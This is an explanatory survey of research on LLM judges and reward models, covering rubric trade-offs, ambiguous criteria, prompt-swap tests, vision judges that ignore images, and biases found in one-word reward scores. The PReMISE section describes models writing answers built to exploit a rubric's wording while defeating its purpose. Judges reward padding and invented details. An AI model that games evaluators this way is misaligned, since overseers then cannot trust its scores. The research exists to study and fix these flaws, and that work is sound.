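Reasoning helps a judge follow a rule, but it can't recover a trade-off that the rubric omits. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, read the full text of 200 conflicts in both orders. When the prompt contained the rule, the model deferred in all 400 judgments. When the prompt left the trade-offs open and allowed an explanation, the model named a winner in 176 (44%). In 119 of those (29.8% of all 400), it stated no premise for the choice, and 52 of the 119 replies contained only criterion scores and a verdict. The required output format also differed between the two prompts, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

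The model's choices also depended on how many criteria favored each answer. It named a winner in 5% of conflicts when the criteria split one to one, 66% when they split two to one and 96% when they split four to one. When the split was uneven and it named a winner, it always picked the answer ahead on more criteria. In 33 of the 52 verdicts for which it clearly stated a premise, it appealed to the number of criteria.

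These picks are easier to defend than the smaller models' picks because they broke no instruction. Someone who lists five criteria without weights may well want them to count equally. Pan and colleagues accept a majority verdict as long as the judge states that it counted the criteria equally, since the user can then reject that assumption.

Counting the criteria each answer passes, when the rubric doesn't say to do so, is a problem because the result depends on how the rubric's author divided the list. Splitting one criterion into two doubles its weight. Three of the five criteria in TradeoffBench concern format, length and a required word, so an answer that passes only those three scores higher by count than one that is only correct and complete.

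In the main test, the answers had no wording, length or layout for a judge to prefer, and the models fell back on counting and position. Surface features are therefore only one of the things an evaluator can fall back on when a task gives little context. With real answers, counting may also look like a bias towards length. Longer answers have more room to satisfy items such as "mentions cost", so a judge that counts satisfied items will often choose them even if it has no preference for length. Win rates can't distinguish this kind of counting from a length bias.

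### Whose scores the rule uses

With real answers, judges and people may also disagree about the criteria themselves. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between pairs of answers. For each pair, four people rated which answer was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless, and which was better overall. In 23 of the pairs that Pan and colleagues examined, all four people agreed on which answer was ahead on each criterion, and each answer was ahead on at least one.

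Four reasoning judges received these 23 pairs in both orders and were told to defer on conflicts. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and three Qwen models did so in 25 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. None of them broke the rule, because whenever a judge named a winner, it had scored the criteria in a way that left no conflict.

In 7 of the 23 pairs, human raters who agreed on which answer was better on each criterion still chose different overall winners. In four of those seven pairs, some of these raters had given identical scores on the five-point scale. They appear to have weighted the criteria differently, so no single set of weights would have matched all their choices.

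The researchers removed the AI judge and applied the strict Pareto rule to human scores to measure how much the source of the scores matters. Using a person's own scores, the rule picked a winner that contradicted that person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). Using the average scores of the other three raters, it did so in 780 cases (28.8%). A single other rater's scores did about as badly, so averaging was not the cause.

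The 0.6% may make the rule look better than it is, since people who already have a favourite may mark the criteria to match. But the larger figure means that an evaluator could apply a rubric without error, using one reader's honest scores, and still pick the wrong answer for another reader more than a quarter of the time.

People can also settle part of a trade-off in advance by limiting how much weight each criterion can carry. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a collection of human comparisons with four criteria and an overall winner. The strict Pareto rule decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Requiring each criterion to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight raised that share to 80.5%. These limits also settle three-to-one conflicts, because the three criteria together carry at least 60% of the weight and the fourth carries at most 40%.

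The new decisions contradicted the rater's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for those the Pareto rule had already made. So when three criteria favour one answer and one favours the other, counting criteria predicts these raters' choices well, at least when the count uses their own scores. But counting is not neutral, because it gives every criterion the same weight. If the criterion for trust, ethics and safety may carry up to 55% of the weight, 238 of the 756 new decisions become undecided again, because in those cases it alone favours the other answer.

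### One reading of a contested word

A rubric's criteria, as well as their weights, may be open to interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines ambiguity collapse as a language model settling on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people would normally decide.

They distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact threshold. Defining a rubric's terms can remove ambiguity but helps less with vagueness. Some borderline cases will remain, and a judge that must return a verdict will put them on one side or the other.

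One of their examples is a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers. It relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which political traditions understand differently. To produce a score, the judge must choose one interpretation, and the score doesn't show which one it chose.

Another example comes from Anthropic's constitution, a set of written principles for training its models. In an experiment that Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite, a panel of judge models applied these principles to a range of scenarios and disagreed in 85% of them about what counted as humanity's benefit. The researchers who ran the experiment treated disagreement as noise and proposed to reduce it with tighter rules or a fixed method of interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that several answers are defensible. They would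 find unanimous judges more worrying, because the agreement would hide that anyone had made a choice.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions also settle the meaning of open terms, and that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. They argue that models differ because a model applies one reading on a very large scale, users tend to take its output as final, and there is usually no procedure for appeal. They illustrate this conceptual argument with cases but do not measure how often reducing a term to one reading leads to a bad verdict.

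One remedy they discuss is a moderation system that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. This would catch readings that depend on the wording, but not a default that every paraphrase triggers. Counting criteria might be such a default.

### Rewriting vague rubrics

If judges disagree because a clause has several readings, rewriting that clause is an obvious repair. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They divided existing rubrics into clauses, found the ones on which the judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite only those. They gave it examples and the judges' reasons but no human ratings. For comparison, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses picked at random.

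On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to about 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Rewriting random clauses produced almost none of this gain. But the judges came no closer to human experts, as their rank correlation with the experts' scores changed by −0.007, with a margin of error of about 0.03. On medical conversations and on chat about supplied facts, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

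This is what one would expect if the editor replaces an open clause with one of its possible readings. The judges then converge on that reading, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it is the one the experts had in mind. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly less after the disputed clauses were rewritten than after random ones were, though each difference could be due to chance. Other changes seem to help more. Han and Kim cite experiments in which representative examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to bring judges closer to people, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further away.

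Human choices can guide the rewriting of a rubric. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026) treats a rubric as part of a measuring instrument, so the same judge with two different rubrics counts as two evaluators. In the paper's example, a rubric calls for answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear". This is vague enough that a judge may give a reply a high score for its fluency, even if it promises a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics.

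PReMISE starts from 1,000 pairs of answers labelled with the one that people preferred. A model lists the main differences within each pair, and the system merges these lists into 20 reusable criteria. Some criteria separate the answers in many pairs without predicting which one people chose. For example, answers often differ in length, but the longer one may win only about half the time. One repair therefore keeps only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scores higher. This raised the judges' accuracy in predicting new human choices from 65.0% to 68.6%, which brought PReMISE up to the level of five rival methods of producing rubrics, which scored between 67.5% and 68.7%.

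The other repair deals with answers that exploit a criterion's wording. A model wrote answers designed to score highly on one criterion while defeating its purpose, and a separate model checked whether each one succeeded. Before the repair, 46.4% did. Roy and colleagues then had a model revise the criteria, for instance by naming what the judge should not reward or by capping the score when a requirement is missing. They kept a revision only if the judges still agreed with one another about as well as before. The success rate fell to 36.0%, and accuracy in predicting human choices hardly changed.

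People confirmed only about 73% of a sample of the exploits that the checking model identified. The unrepaired criteria were also easier to exploit than those of some less specific rivals. Roy and colleagues explain that a precise criterion gives an attacker a precise target, so making a rubric more concrete can open new loopholes while closing old ones.

A rubric may also omit criteria. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had a model generate criteria for four legal review tasks. The full pool covered 88% of the items in expert rubrics, but the top 60 in an automatic ranking covered only 35%.

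Neither PReMISE repair assigns weights to the criteria, so a judge still has to combine up to 20 of them without guidance on how. The campus rubric has the same gap with only four criteria. Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge that Roy and colleagues tested, predicted human choices less well with the selected criteria than with no rubric.

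## Taking the prompt or the image away

Experimenters can test what an evaluator relies on by removing context as well as by adding it. If an answer gets nearly the same score when its question is missing or comes from another conversation, the score must depend almost entirely on the answer. A large change in score shows that the question matters, but not that the evaluator gives it the right weight.

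### Swapping the question

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 1,038 answers from HelpSteer2, a collection with human ratings of helpfulness, and changed the prompts attached to them. Six reward models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scored every answer under its original prompt and under several replacements.

Replacing the original prompt with a random, unrelated one tests whether the score drops when the answer doesn't fit the question at all. Using an unrelated prompt of about the same length rules out prompt length as the cause of a change in score. The nearest neighbour, which is the most similar other prompt in the collection, tests whether a shared subject is enough to keep the score high. A related task stays close to the original but asks for something else, which separates the effect of the subject from that of the request. A paraphrase asks for the same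 thing in other words, so the score should hardly change.

The table shows how far each model's average score fell, in standard deviations of its original scores. For paraphrases, it shows the average shift in either direction. Skywork V2, Skywork v0.2 and Tulu 3 were trained on pairs of answers, while ArmoRM, URM and DPA were trained on ratings of single answers.

| Replacement prompt | Skywork V2 | Skywork v0.2 | Tulu 3 | ArmoRM | URM | DPA |
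|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 3.16 | 3.60 | 1.09 | 3.65 | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| Unrelated, equal length | 3.14 | 3.62 | 1.06 | 3.65 | 3.25 | 3.35 |
| Nearest neighbour | 3.04 | 3.31 | 1.16 | 3.16 | 3.12 | 2.93 |
| Related task | 2.16 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 1.90 | 2.16 | 1.77 |
| Paraphrase | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The prompt affects the scores of all these models. Five models' scores fell by about three standard deviations or more when an answer was paired with an unrelated prompt, whatever the prompt's length. They fell less when the prompt set a related task, which suggests that part of the score depends on the subject alone. Tulu 3's scores changed much less, but answers still scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four unrelated prompts in 88% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

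A vague prompt differs from its fuller version by a few details, so the replacement questions closest to the original are the most relevant to thin context. In a further test on fewer than 200 prompts per condition, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used questions that covered only part of the original request or asked for more than it did. With these questions, the average loss was only 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations.

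A formatting mistake can also easily spoil the test. The input to a reward model should end with a special marker, and leaving it out cut URM's loss under an unrelated prompt from 3.25 to 0.28. An experimenter who made this mistake could conclude that the question doesn't affect this model's scores.

### A large drop with the same winner

Suppose a reward model gives a short, accurate answer 2.0 points for content. A longer, weaker answer gets 1.5 for content and 0.8 for length, so it wins by 2.3 to 2.0. If both answers are then paired with an unrelated prompt and each loses 3 points for being off topic, the longer answer still wins, by −0.7 to −1.0. The large drop in the substitution test would correctly show that the model uses the prompt, but not that length decided the comparison.

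An evaluator can therefore pass the test easily and still give surface features too much weight. Two answers to one question are usually both on topic, so penalizing off-topic answers does little to separate them.

A controlled experiment in the same work gave a similar result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on the same preference data, some to predict ratings of single answers and some with the Bradley-Terry loss. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained to predict ratings lost 2.75 standard deviations under unrelated prompts, while the Bradley-Terry models lost 2.00. Yet the two kinds picked the preferred answer from held-out pairs about equally often, 74% and 75% of the time. At 0.6 billion parameters, the models trained to predict ratings again lost more, but they were also less accurate, at 69% against 73%.

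### One instruction for every answer

The generic prompt replaces every question with the same fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." The only user information left is what can be inferred from the answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report the results mainly as a between-prompt share, the fraction of the variation in scores that is between groups of answers to different prompts. The share would be 1 if all answers to the same prompt scored the same but scores differed between prompts, and about 0 if every prompt had the same average score.

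With the real prompts, the six models had shares of 0.34 to 0.64, compared with roughly zero for the human ratings. When every answer had the same prompt, the models' shares were still 0.44 to 0.59. The shares for two recent judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also hardly changed. Answers to the same question resemble each other, and evaluators respond to whatever those answers have in common. Adjusting for length lowered the reward models' shares by at most 0.05, so length is not the main explanation.

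Although the share stayed stable, the scores themselves changed. On the older HelpSteer collection, where each prompt has four rated answers, the reward models' average score per prompt correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Under the generic prompt, the scores still varied systematically, but the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

The same happened among answers to a single question, which is closer to how developers use these models in training. With the real prompt, answers that humans rated one standard deviation higher scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher on average. Under the generic prompt, this fell to about 0.2 for Tulu 3, ArmoRM and DPA, to zero for Skywork V2, and slightly below zero for Skywork v0.2 and URM. So these models do use the question to rank answers, and without it the ranking depends on something else, which the experiment doesn't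 identify. The generic prompt is also unlike the prompts in the models' training data, which may explain some of the change.

Some prompts attract better answers than others, so clustering by prompt is not an error in itself. This matters for selecting good training data from answers to many different prompts, which is the main question in *Poolwise*. Bradley-Terry training uses only the gaps within each prompt, so it doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. One possible correction is to subtract each prompt's typical score, which keeps the ranking within every prompt. But this removed useful information about differences between prompts when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did it and kept the top 30% of HelpSteer answers. The average helpfulness of those answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

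Sensitivity to the prompt does not identify the reward model that is best at selecting helpful answers. Among nine evaluators, the one with the largest loss under unrelated prompts selected slightly less helpful answers than the best evaluator did.

### Judges that barely use the image

Some judges compare two answers to a question about an image, and a correct verdict often depends on checking the answers against the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) removed the image and measured how often the judges still agreed with human preferences. On the larger of two benchmarks, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.5% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 66.9% to 64.9%. One older model did slightly better without the image. Across six judges and both benchmarks, the image never added more than about 4 points to accuracy.

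Zou and colleagues attribute this to informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding facts, explanations or examples. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park. One answer explains that the picture doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and falsely says it is carved on a bench. The judge prefers the invented name, although the same model answers that the name cannot be determined when asked the question directly. Zou and colleagues give examples of this mismatch but do not report how often it occurs.

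To measure the preference, they had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative without seeing the image. People who repeated the task on samples agreed with it more than 90% of the time. Informativeness bias is then a difference between two accuracies:

informativeness bias = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when people preferred the less informative one

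Length bias is calculated the same way, with "longer" and "shorter" in place of "more informative" and "less informative". GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the pairs in which people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the pairs in which they preferred the less informative one, so its informativeness bias was 59.0 points. Its length bias was 32.9 points. Gemini-2.5-Flash had an informativeness bias of 40.6 points and a length bias of 9.9.

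People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs on this benchmark. A rule that always picked that answer, without reading the question or looking at the image, would score 68%, slightly more than GPT-4o did with the image. When Zou and colleagues removed pairs until the more informative answer was wrong half the time, the same judges' accuracy fell from above 65% to around 55%, slightly above chance. Averaging the two accuracies gives about 56% for GPT-4o and 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

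The measure probably overstates the error. The judges' instructions list depth and level of detail among the criteria, so an informative answer deserves some credit. A judge that weighs accuracy and detail sensibly but sometimes misreads the picture will do better when both criteria favour the same answer than when they conflict. It will therefore show a positive bias by this definition.

Informativeness also isn't strictly a surface feature, because adding a claim changes an answer's content. The judge errs by crediting the claim without checking it. To separate informativeness from length, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordy phrasing until the two answers were within five words of each other. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7, so length seems to explain some of the bias but not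 most of it. But padding can also make an answer worse. If a judge penalizes repetition, it will reject more of the padded answers that people had preferred, and some of the remaining measured bias will come from that penalty.

Removing the image increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. This directly tests the effect of thin context, but the result would be the same if the judge's preference for detail stayed constant, because that preference would decide more verdicts when the judge can't check the answers against the image.

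### Correcting the answers before comparing them

One remedy is to have the judge answer the question itself and compare both candidates with its own reply, but Zou and colleagues found that this made judges reject true details simply because their own reply had not mentioned them. In their alternative, BIRCH, the judge first corrects each answer against the image, for instance by changing "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" if the picture doesn't show the exact model. It then merges the corrected answers into one reference text and compares the original answers with that, so every detail in the candidates has a checked counterpart.

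A rough calculation helps to separate two possible effects of these remedies. Suppose that the log-odds of a correct verdict are a + b when people preferred the more informative answer and a − b when they preferred the less informative one. Then b is the pull of informativeness, and a is the pull of everything else that favours the answer people preferred. Treating all pairs as alike, GPT-4o's accuracies give these values:

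| Method | Correct, preferred answer more informative | Correct, preferred answer less informative | Correct overall | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 85.3% | 26.3% | 66.5% | 0.36 | 1.39 |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 80.7% | 31.8% | 65.1% | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| BIRCH | 90.1% | 45.3% | 75.8% | 1.01 | 1.20 |

Comparing the candidates with the judge's own answer weakens the pull of informativeness but doesn't strengthen the pull towards the preferred answer, so overall accuracy doesn't improve. BIRCH weakens the pull of informativeness only a little but nearly triples the pull towards the preferred answer. By this estimate, most of BIRCH's benefit comes from giving the judge better evidence rather than from removing the bias.

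BIRCH raised accuracy for all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. Judges with better vision tended to gain more, since they can correct more of the errors. The method roughly doubled the running time of the one judge that Zou and colleagues timed. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was wrong on more than half of the pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer. Sometimes the reference text still contained the false detail, and sometimes the judge preferred the more informative answer even though the reference was sound.

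### Recovering the prompt from the answer

The same idea can serve as a training signal for reward models. If an answer responds closely to its prompt, a reader should be able to work out roughly what the prompt was from the answer. Compliments and padding should not help, because they would fit almost any prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to guess the prompt from the answer.

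They began with 20,000 prompts and gathered four answers to each, three of them from different language models. Llama-3-8B processed each answer, and a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes a model's internal state as a long list of features with only a few active, turned the result into a vector u. The decoder is a linear map, with weights L and offset c, from u to an estimate of the vector v that Llama-3-8B produces for the prompt. Its error is the score for the answer:

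s = ‖L u + c − v‖²

A lower score means that the answer reveals more about its prompt. Training on several answers to the same prompt should help the decoder ignore style, because the answers share a request but their quirks differ and average out. Lu and colleagues prove a version of this claim, assuming that style is independent of the prompt. In practice, style often depends on the prompt. For example, a request for instructions tends to produce a numbered list, which the decoder could learn to use as a clue.

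The score then enters the Bradley-Terry loss for the reward model. For a chosen answer with reward r₁ and score s₁, and a rejected one with r₂ and s₂, the loss becomes

−log sigmoid( (r₁ − r₂) + k (s₁ − s₂) )

where k sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that ordinary training would settle on a reward gap of 2 for some pair. If the chosen answer reveals the prompt better, so that k(s₁ − s₂) = −1, the gap has to grow to 3 to reach the same loss. If it reveals the prompt less well and the term is +1, a gap of 1 is enough. Training therefore learns more from labels that agree with the decoder and less from labels that may reflect a taste for padding or flattery. A sufficiently flexible reward model would end up with the ordinary reward minus k times s.

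Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 pairs of answers. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each chosen answer to be longer or more flattering without changing its facts, and the decoder gave the original the better score in 87.7% of cases. The decoder favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Lu and colleagues regard the second result as a good sign, because it shows that the decoder has not simply learned to copy human preferences along with their biases. It also shows that the signal can do little alone. Both answers in a pair usually attempt the same request, so both reveal the prompt, and the decoder's score does not show which attempt succeeded. They acknowledge that the decoder may reward an answer that is on topic but false. Their argument that the correction strengthens the influence of the prompt also depends on chosen answers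 usually having better decoder scores than rejected ones, but the difference was slight in the reward model's training data.

Reward models trained with the correction did improve on RewardBench, a standard test of whether they pick the better answer. A 9-billion-parameter model rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, and a 2-billion-parameter model from 72.5% to 74.5%. A rival method, which adds training examples to break the link between style and reward, reached 85.9% and 75.5%, doing better than the correction only at the smaller size. Lu and colleagues chose k by comparing results on RewardBench, which probably makes their gains look somewhat larger than they would be on a fresh test.

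Rewritten answers test the effect more directly. Given a long and a short version of the same answer, the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model favoured one length in about 75% of pairs, while the corrected model chose each length about equally often. When both versions were long but one drifted slightly off topic, the ordinary model preferred the on-topic version exactly half the time, and the corrected model did so 64% of the time. A reward model can therefore miss a mild drift from the question, even though the models in *Poolwise* reacted strongly when the question was completely unrelated.

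When each reward model picked the best of eight answers, the corrected model's choices were about 3% shorter than the uncorrected model's. The raw win rate against GPT-4 stayed at 41.0%, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

The correction hurts the reward model when a good answer should not do what the prompt asks. A refusal to help with something dangerous contains less information about the request than a compliant answer, so the decoder gives it a worse score. Lu and colleagues switch the correction off for the roughly 7% of training pairs in which the chosen answer scores much worse than the rejected one. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench still fell, from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one.

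## Reward scores for every one-word answer

An evaluator also has little to go on when the answer is very short. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. Six of the reward models were built on Meta's Llama 3 language models, which have about 128,000 tokens, and four on Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000. Because each vocabulary is finite, the researchers could rank every possible answer instead of a sample.

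This question comes with almost no context. The answer is a matter of taste, and the prompt includes nothing about the person asking or what they mean by "greatest". A single token also has no room for reasons, examples or layout, so it lacks most of the surface features that evaluators usually reward. The question rules out much of the vocabulary, including fragments of computer code, but it gives no reason to rank love above freedom or hope.

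### Love, freedom and capital letters

A form of "love" ranked first for eight of the ten models, and the other two ranked "LIFE" and "freedom" first. Some models also gave high scores to noncommittal words. One Llama-based model ranked "disputed" third and "opinion" fourth, and another ranked "subjective" third.

Rankings can differ widely even between two models from the same developer. The one built on Gemma gave high scores to "love", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama gave high scores to "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's went mostly to code fragments.

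The lists also happen to show the effect of capitalization alone, because the vocabularies include some words in both capitals and lower case. In the Llama-based model, "love" scored 2.28 and "LOVE" scored 3.25, nearly as high as "freedom" at 3.36. By the Bradley-Terry formula, "LOVE" would beat "love" 72% of the time.

Bold type had a larger effect in the Gemma-based model. Christian and colleagues searched automatically for short strings with very high scores, and one they found was "LOVE" with the asterisks that mark bold type. It scored 9.0, compared with 4.6 for the plain word. The model is small and the search was meant to find extreme cases, but formatting can evidently affect the score of even a one-word answer.

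### Common words and positive words

Christian and colleagues tested whether familiar words score higher by relating each model's scores to the logarithm of each word's frequency in English. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest" in the question. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more common words.

| Question | Frequency alone | With sentiment held fixed |
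|---|---|---|
| "best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

The second column of counts comes from a regression that also controls for each word's sentiment (how positive or negative it is), so in effect it compares common and rare words that are equally positive. The control is needed because positive words tend to be more common. *Positive words carry less information than negative words* (Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer, 2011) found a correlation of 0.37 between the positivity of 1,034 English words and the logarithm of their frequency on the web.

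Let b be the effect of frequency on the score among words of equal sentiment, and c the effect of sentiment among words of equal frequency. If all three quantities are measured in standard deviations, a regression that leaves out sentiment gives

slope for frequency = b + 0.37 × c

Positive words are good answers to "best", so c is positive there and inflates the slope. They are poor answers to "worst", so c is negative and hides part of any frequency effect. Suppose frequency has the same effect for both questions (b = 0.10), and c is 0.20 for "best" and −0.20 for "worst". Without controlling for sentiment, the slope would be about 0.17 for "best" and 0.03 for "worst". Adding sentiment should therefore weaken the result for "best" and strengthen it for "worst", and the counts changed in those directions.

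Researchers disagree about how closely positivity and word frequency are related. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012), in *Positivity of the English Language*, studied more than 10,000 common words and found that positive ones predominate to about the same degree at every level of frequency. If that held for the words in this test, the control should have made little difference. The fall from ten models to two suggests it did not.

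After the control, the evidence for a frequency effect is weak for "best" and fairly strong for "worst". The counts are a rough guide, because a model isn't counted if its slope falls just short of statistical significance. The count was two for "best" and five for "greatest", even though these mean nearly the same thing and every model scored words very similarly for both.

Even the result for "worst" may not be a bias. "War" and "death" are common words, but they are also better answers than many rare words that are just as negative, so people might favour them too. A bias would mean that reward models favour common words more than people do when both answer the same question, and the researchers did not make that comparison. The regression also included implausible answers, so it doesn't show how much frequency matters when two words are about equally good.

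Familiarity does not always predict a high score. "Sonder" and "LOVE" both rank near the top, but the first is an obscure word and the second is much rarer in ordinary text than "love".

### Opposite questions without opposite scores

The scores for the "worst" question were only partly the reverse of those for the "best" question. Many words scored high for one and low for the other, with "love" and "happiness" scoring high for "best" and "war" and "cancer" scoring high for "worst". But code fragments scored badly for both questions, and non-committal answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well for both.

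Terms for Jewish, Black and gay people also had some of the lowest combined scores in several models. The low scores for both questions suggest a penalty for mentioning the group, because a model that merely rated these groups as bad would have given the words high scores as answers to "worst". Christian and colleagues think the penalty probably comes from preference data in which such words appear mostly in unsafe answers that labellers rejected. This default is unrelated to familiar wording and does more obvious harm.

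The wording of the question also changed which differences between words affected scores most. Scores rose more steeply from mildly to strongly positive words than from strongly to mildly negative ones in nine of the ten models for "best" and eight for "greatest". For "worst", scores on average changed more steeply among negative words, but only five models showed this pattern. Christian and colleagues compare this with experiments in which people pay more attention to an option's merits when choosing and to its faults when rejecting. They suggest that asking labellers only which answer is better may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers.

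### Disagreement between models and with people

Christian and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The human rankings came from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors pairs of things, people or concepts and asks which they rank higher. The data covered 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users among more than 7,000 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The average tau was 0.29 between a model and the human ranking (range 0.22 to 0.39) and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a typical model therefore agreed with people on just under two-thirds of pairs and with another model on just over three-quarters.

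People ranked "Universe" first, but it ranked around 320th on average across the models. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models, "Sports bra" in one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in another. People ranked the answer "Black people" about 200th, while it ranked about 6,600th among the models.

The 0.29 figure is an imperfect measure of error, because visitors to the website are not a representative sample and they saw pictures. Their question was also as vague as the models', since "rank higher" could refer to importance, enjoyment or moral worth. Still, a different kind of test gave a broadly similar result. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested reward models on controversial topics and found them poorly aligned with the opinions of several demographic groups.

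Reward models seem to disagree partly because they started from different language models. In an analysis of the one-word scores, whether two models started from the same family explained about 27% of the variation in how similar their rankings were. But when the analysis also included each model's place on the RewardBench leaderboard, the coefficient for starting family was only 0.05 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.69 for leaderboard place.

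The ten models are a poor sample for separating these two influences because models with similar leaderboard ranks usually share a starting family. In leaderboard order, the first three are based on Gemma, the next six on Llama, and the last, a much smaller model, on Gemma.

### Leakage from pretraining

Christian and colleagues call the frequency result a "mere-exposure effect", named for the human tendency to like things more after repeated exposure. They attribute it to leakage from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. A reward model starts as a language model, so it may keep some of what that model learned about which words are common. Preference training would then adjust those tendencies without fully removing them.

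The frequency result fits this explanation but, as a correlation, cannot establish it. The word counts came from *Word Frequencies in Written and Spoken English* (Leech, Rayson and Wilson, 2001), which used 100 million words of British speech and writing. Llama and Gemma were trained on different text. A word's overall frequency is also not the same as its predictability after a particular question.

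The appendix to the 2025 paper compares the reward scores with the probabilities that Gemma models assign to each token as the start of an answer. Four of the five pretrained models gave the highest probability to "The", perhaps because many replies would begin with it. "Pizza" and "Chocolate" also ranked high for some of them. None of these words came near the top for the reward models, so preference training had greatly changed the ranking. The comparison is informal and does not estimate how much predictability still influences the reward scores.

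The test also covers only single tokens. A whole answer can be easy to predict because of its phrasing and structure even when its words are not especially common.

### What reward models inherit

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, January 2026) gives more direct evidence of inheritance, though for values instead of word frequency. It returns to the contrast between love and freedom, using a word list that psychologists compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

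The same ten reward models scored these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative questions. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

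The researchers then looked for the same split in the language models themselves by comparing the probabilities that one small Gemma model and one small Llama model gave to words from the list. Llama again leaned towards agency and Gemma towards communion, both in the versions trained to act as assistants, from which developers usually build reward models, and in the base models, which have had only pretraining. The split therefore existed before anyone trained the models on preference data.

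A second comparison treats the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. When developers train a policy with the penalty for drifting described earlier, the best possible policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Turning this around gives the reward that would change model 1 into model 2:

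r(x, y) = β × log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

The ratio between a token's probabilities under the two models can be enormous even if neither model is ever likely to produce the token. If its probability is one in a trillion under one model and one in a billion under the other, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which makes the scores of such tokens negligible. A token that rises from 10% to 50% scores 0.3 × 1.6, or about 0.48.

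To check the measure, a Gemma model was trained to favour ten words about authority, and those ten words had the highest scores. In a comparison of the original small Gemma with the small Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama assistant models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

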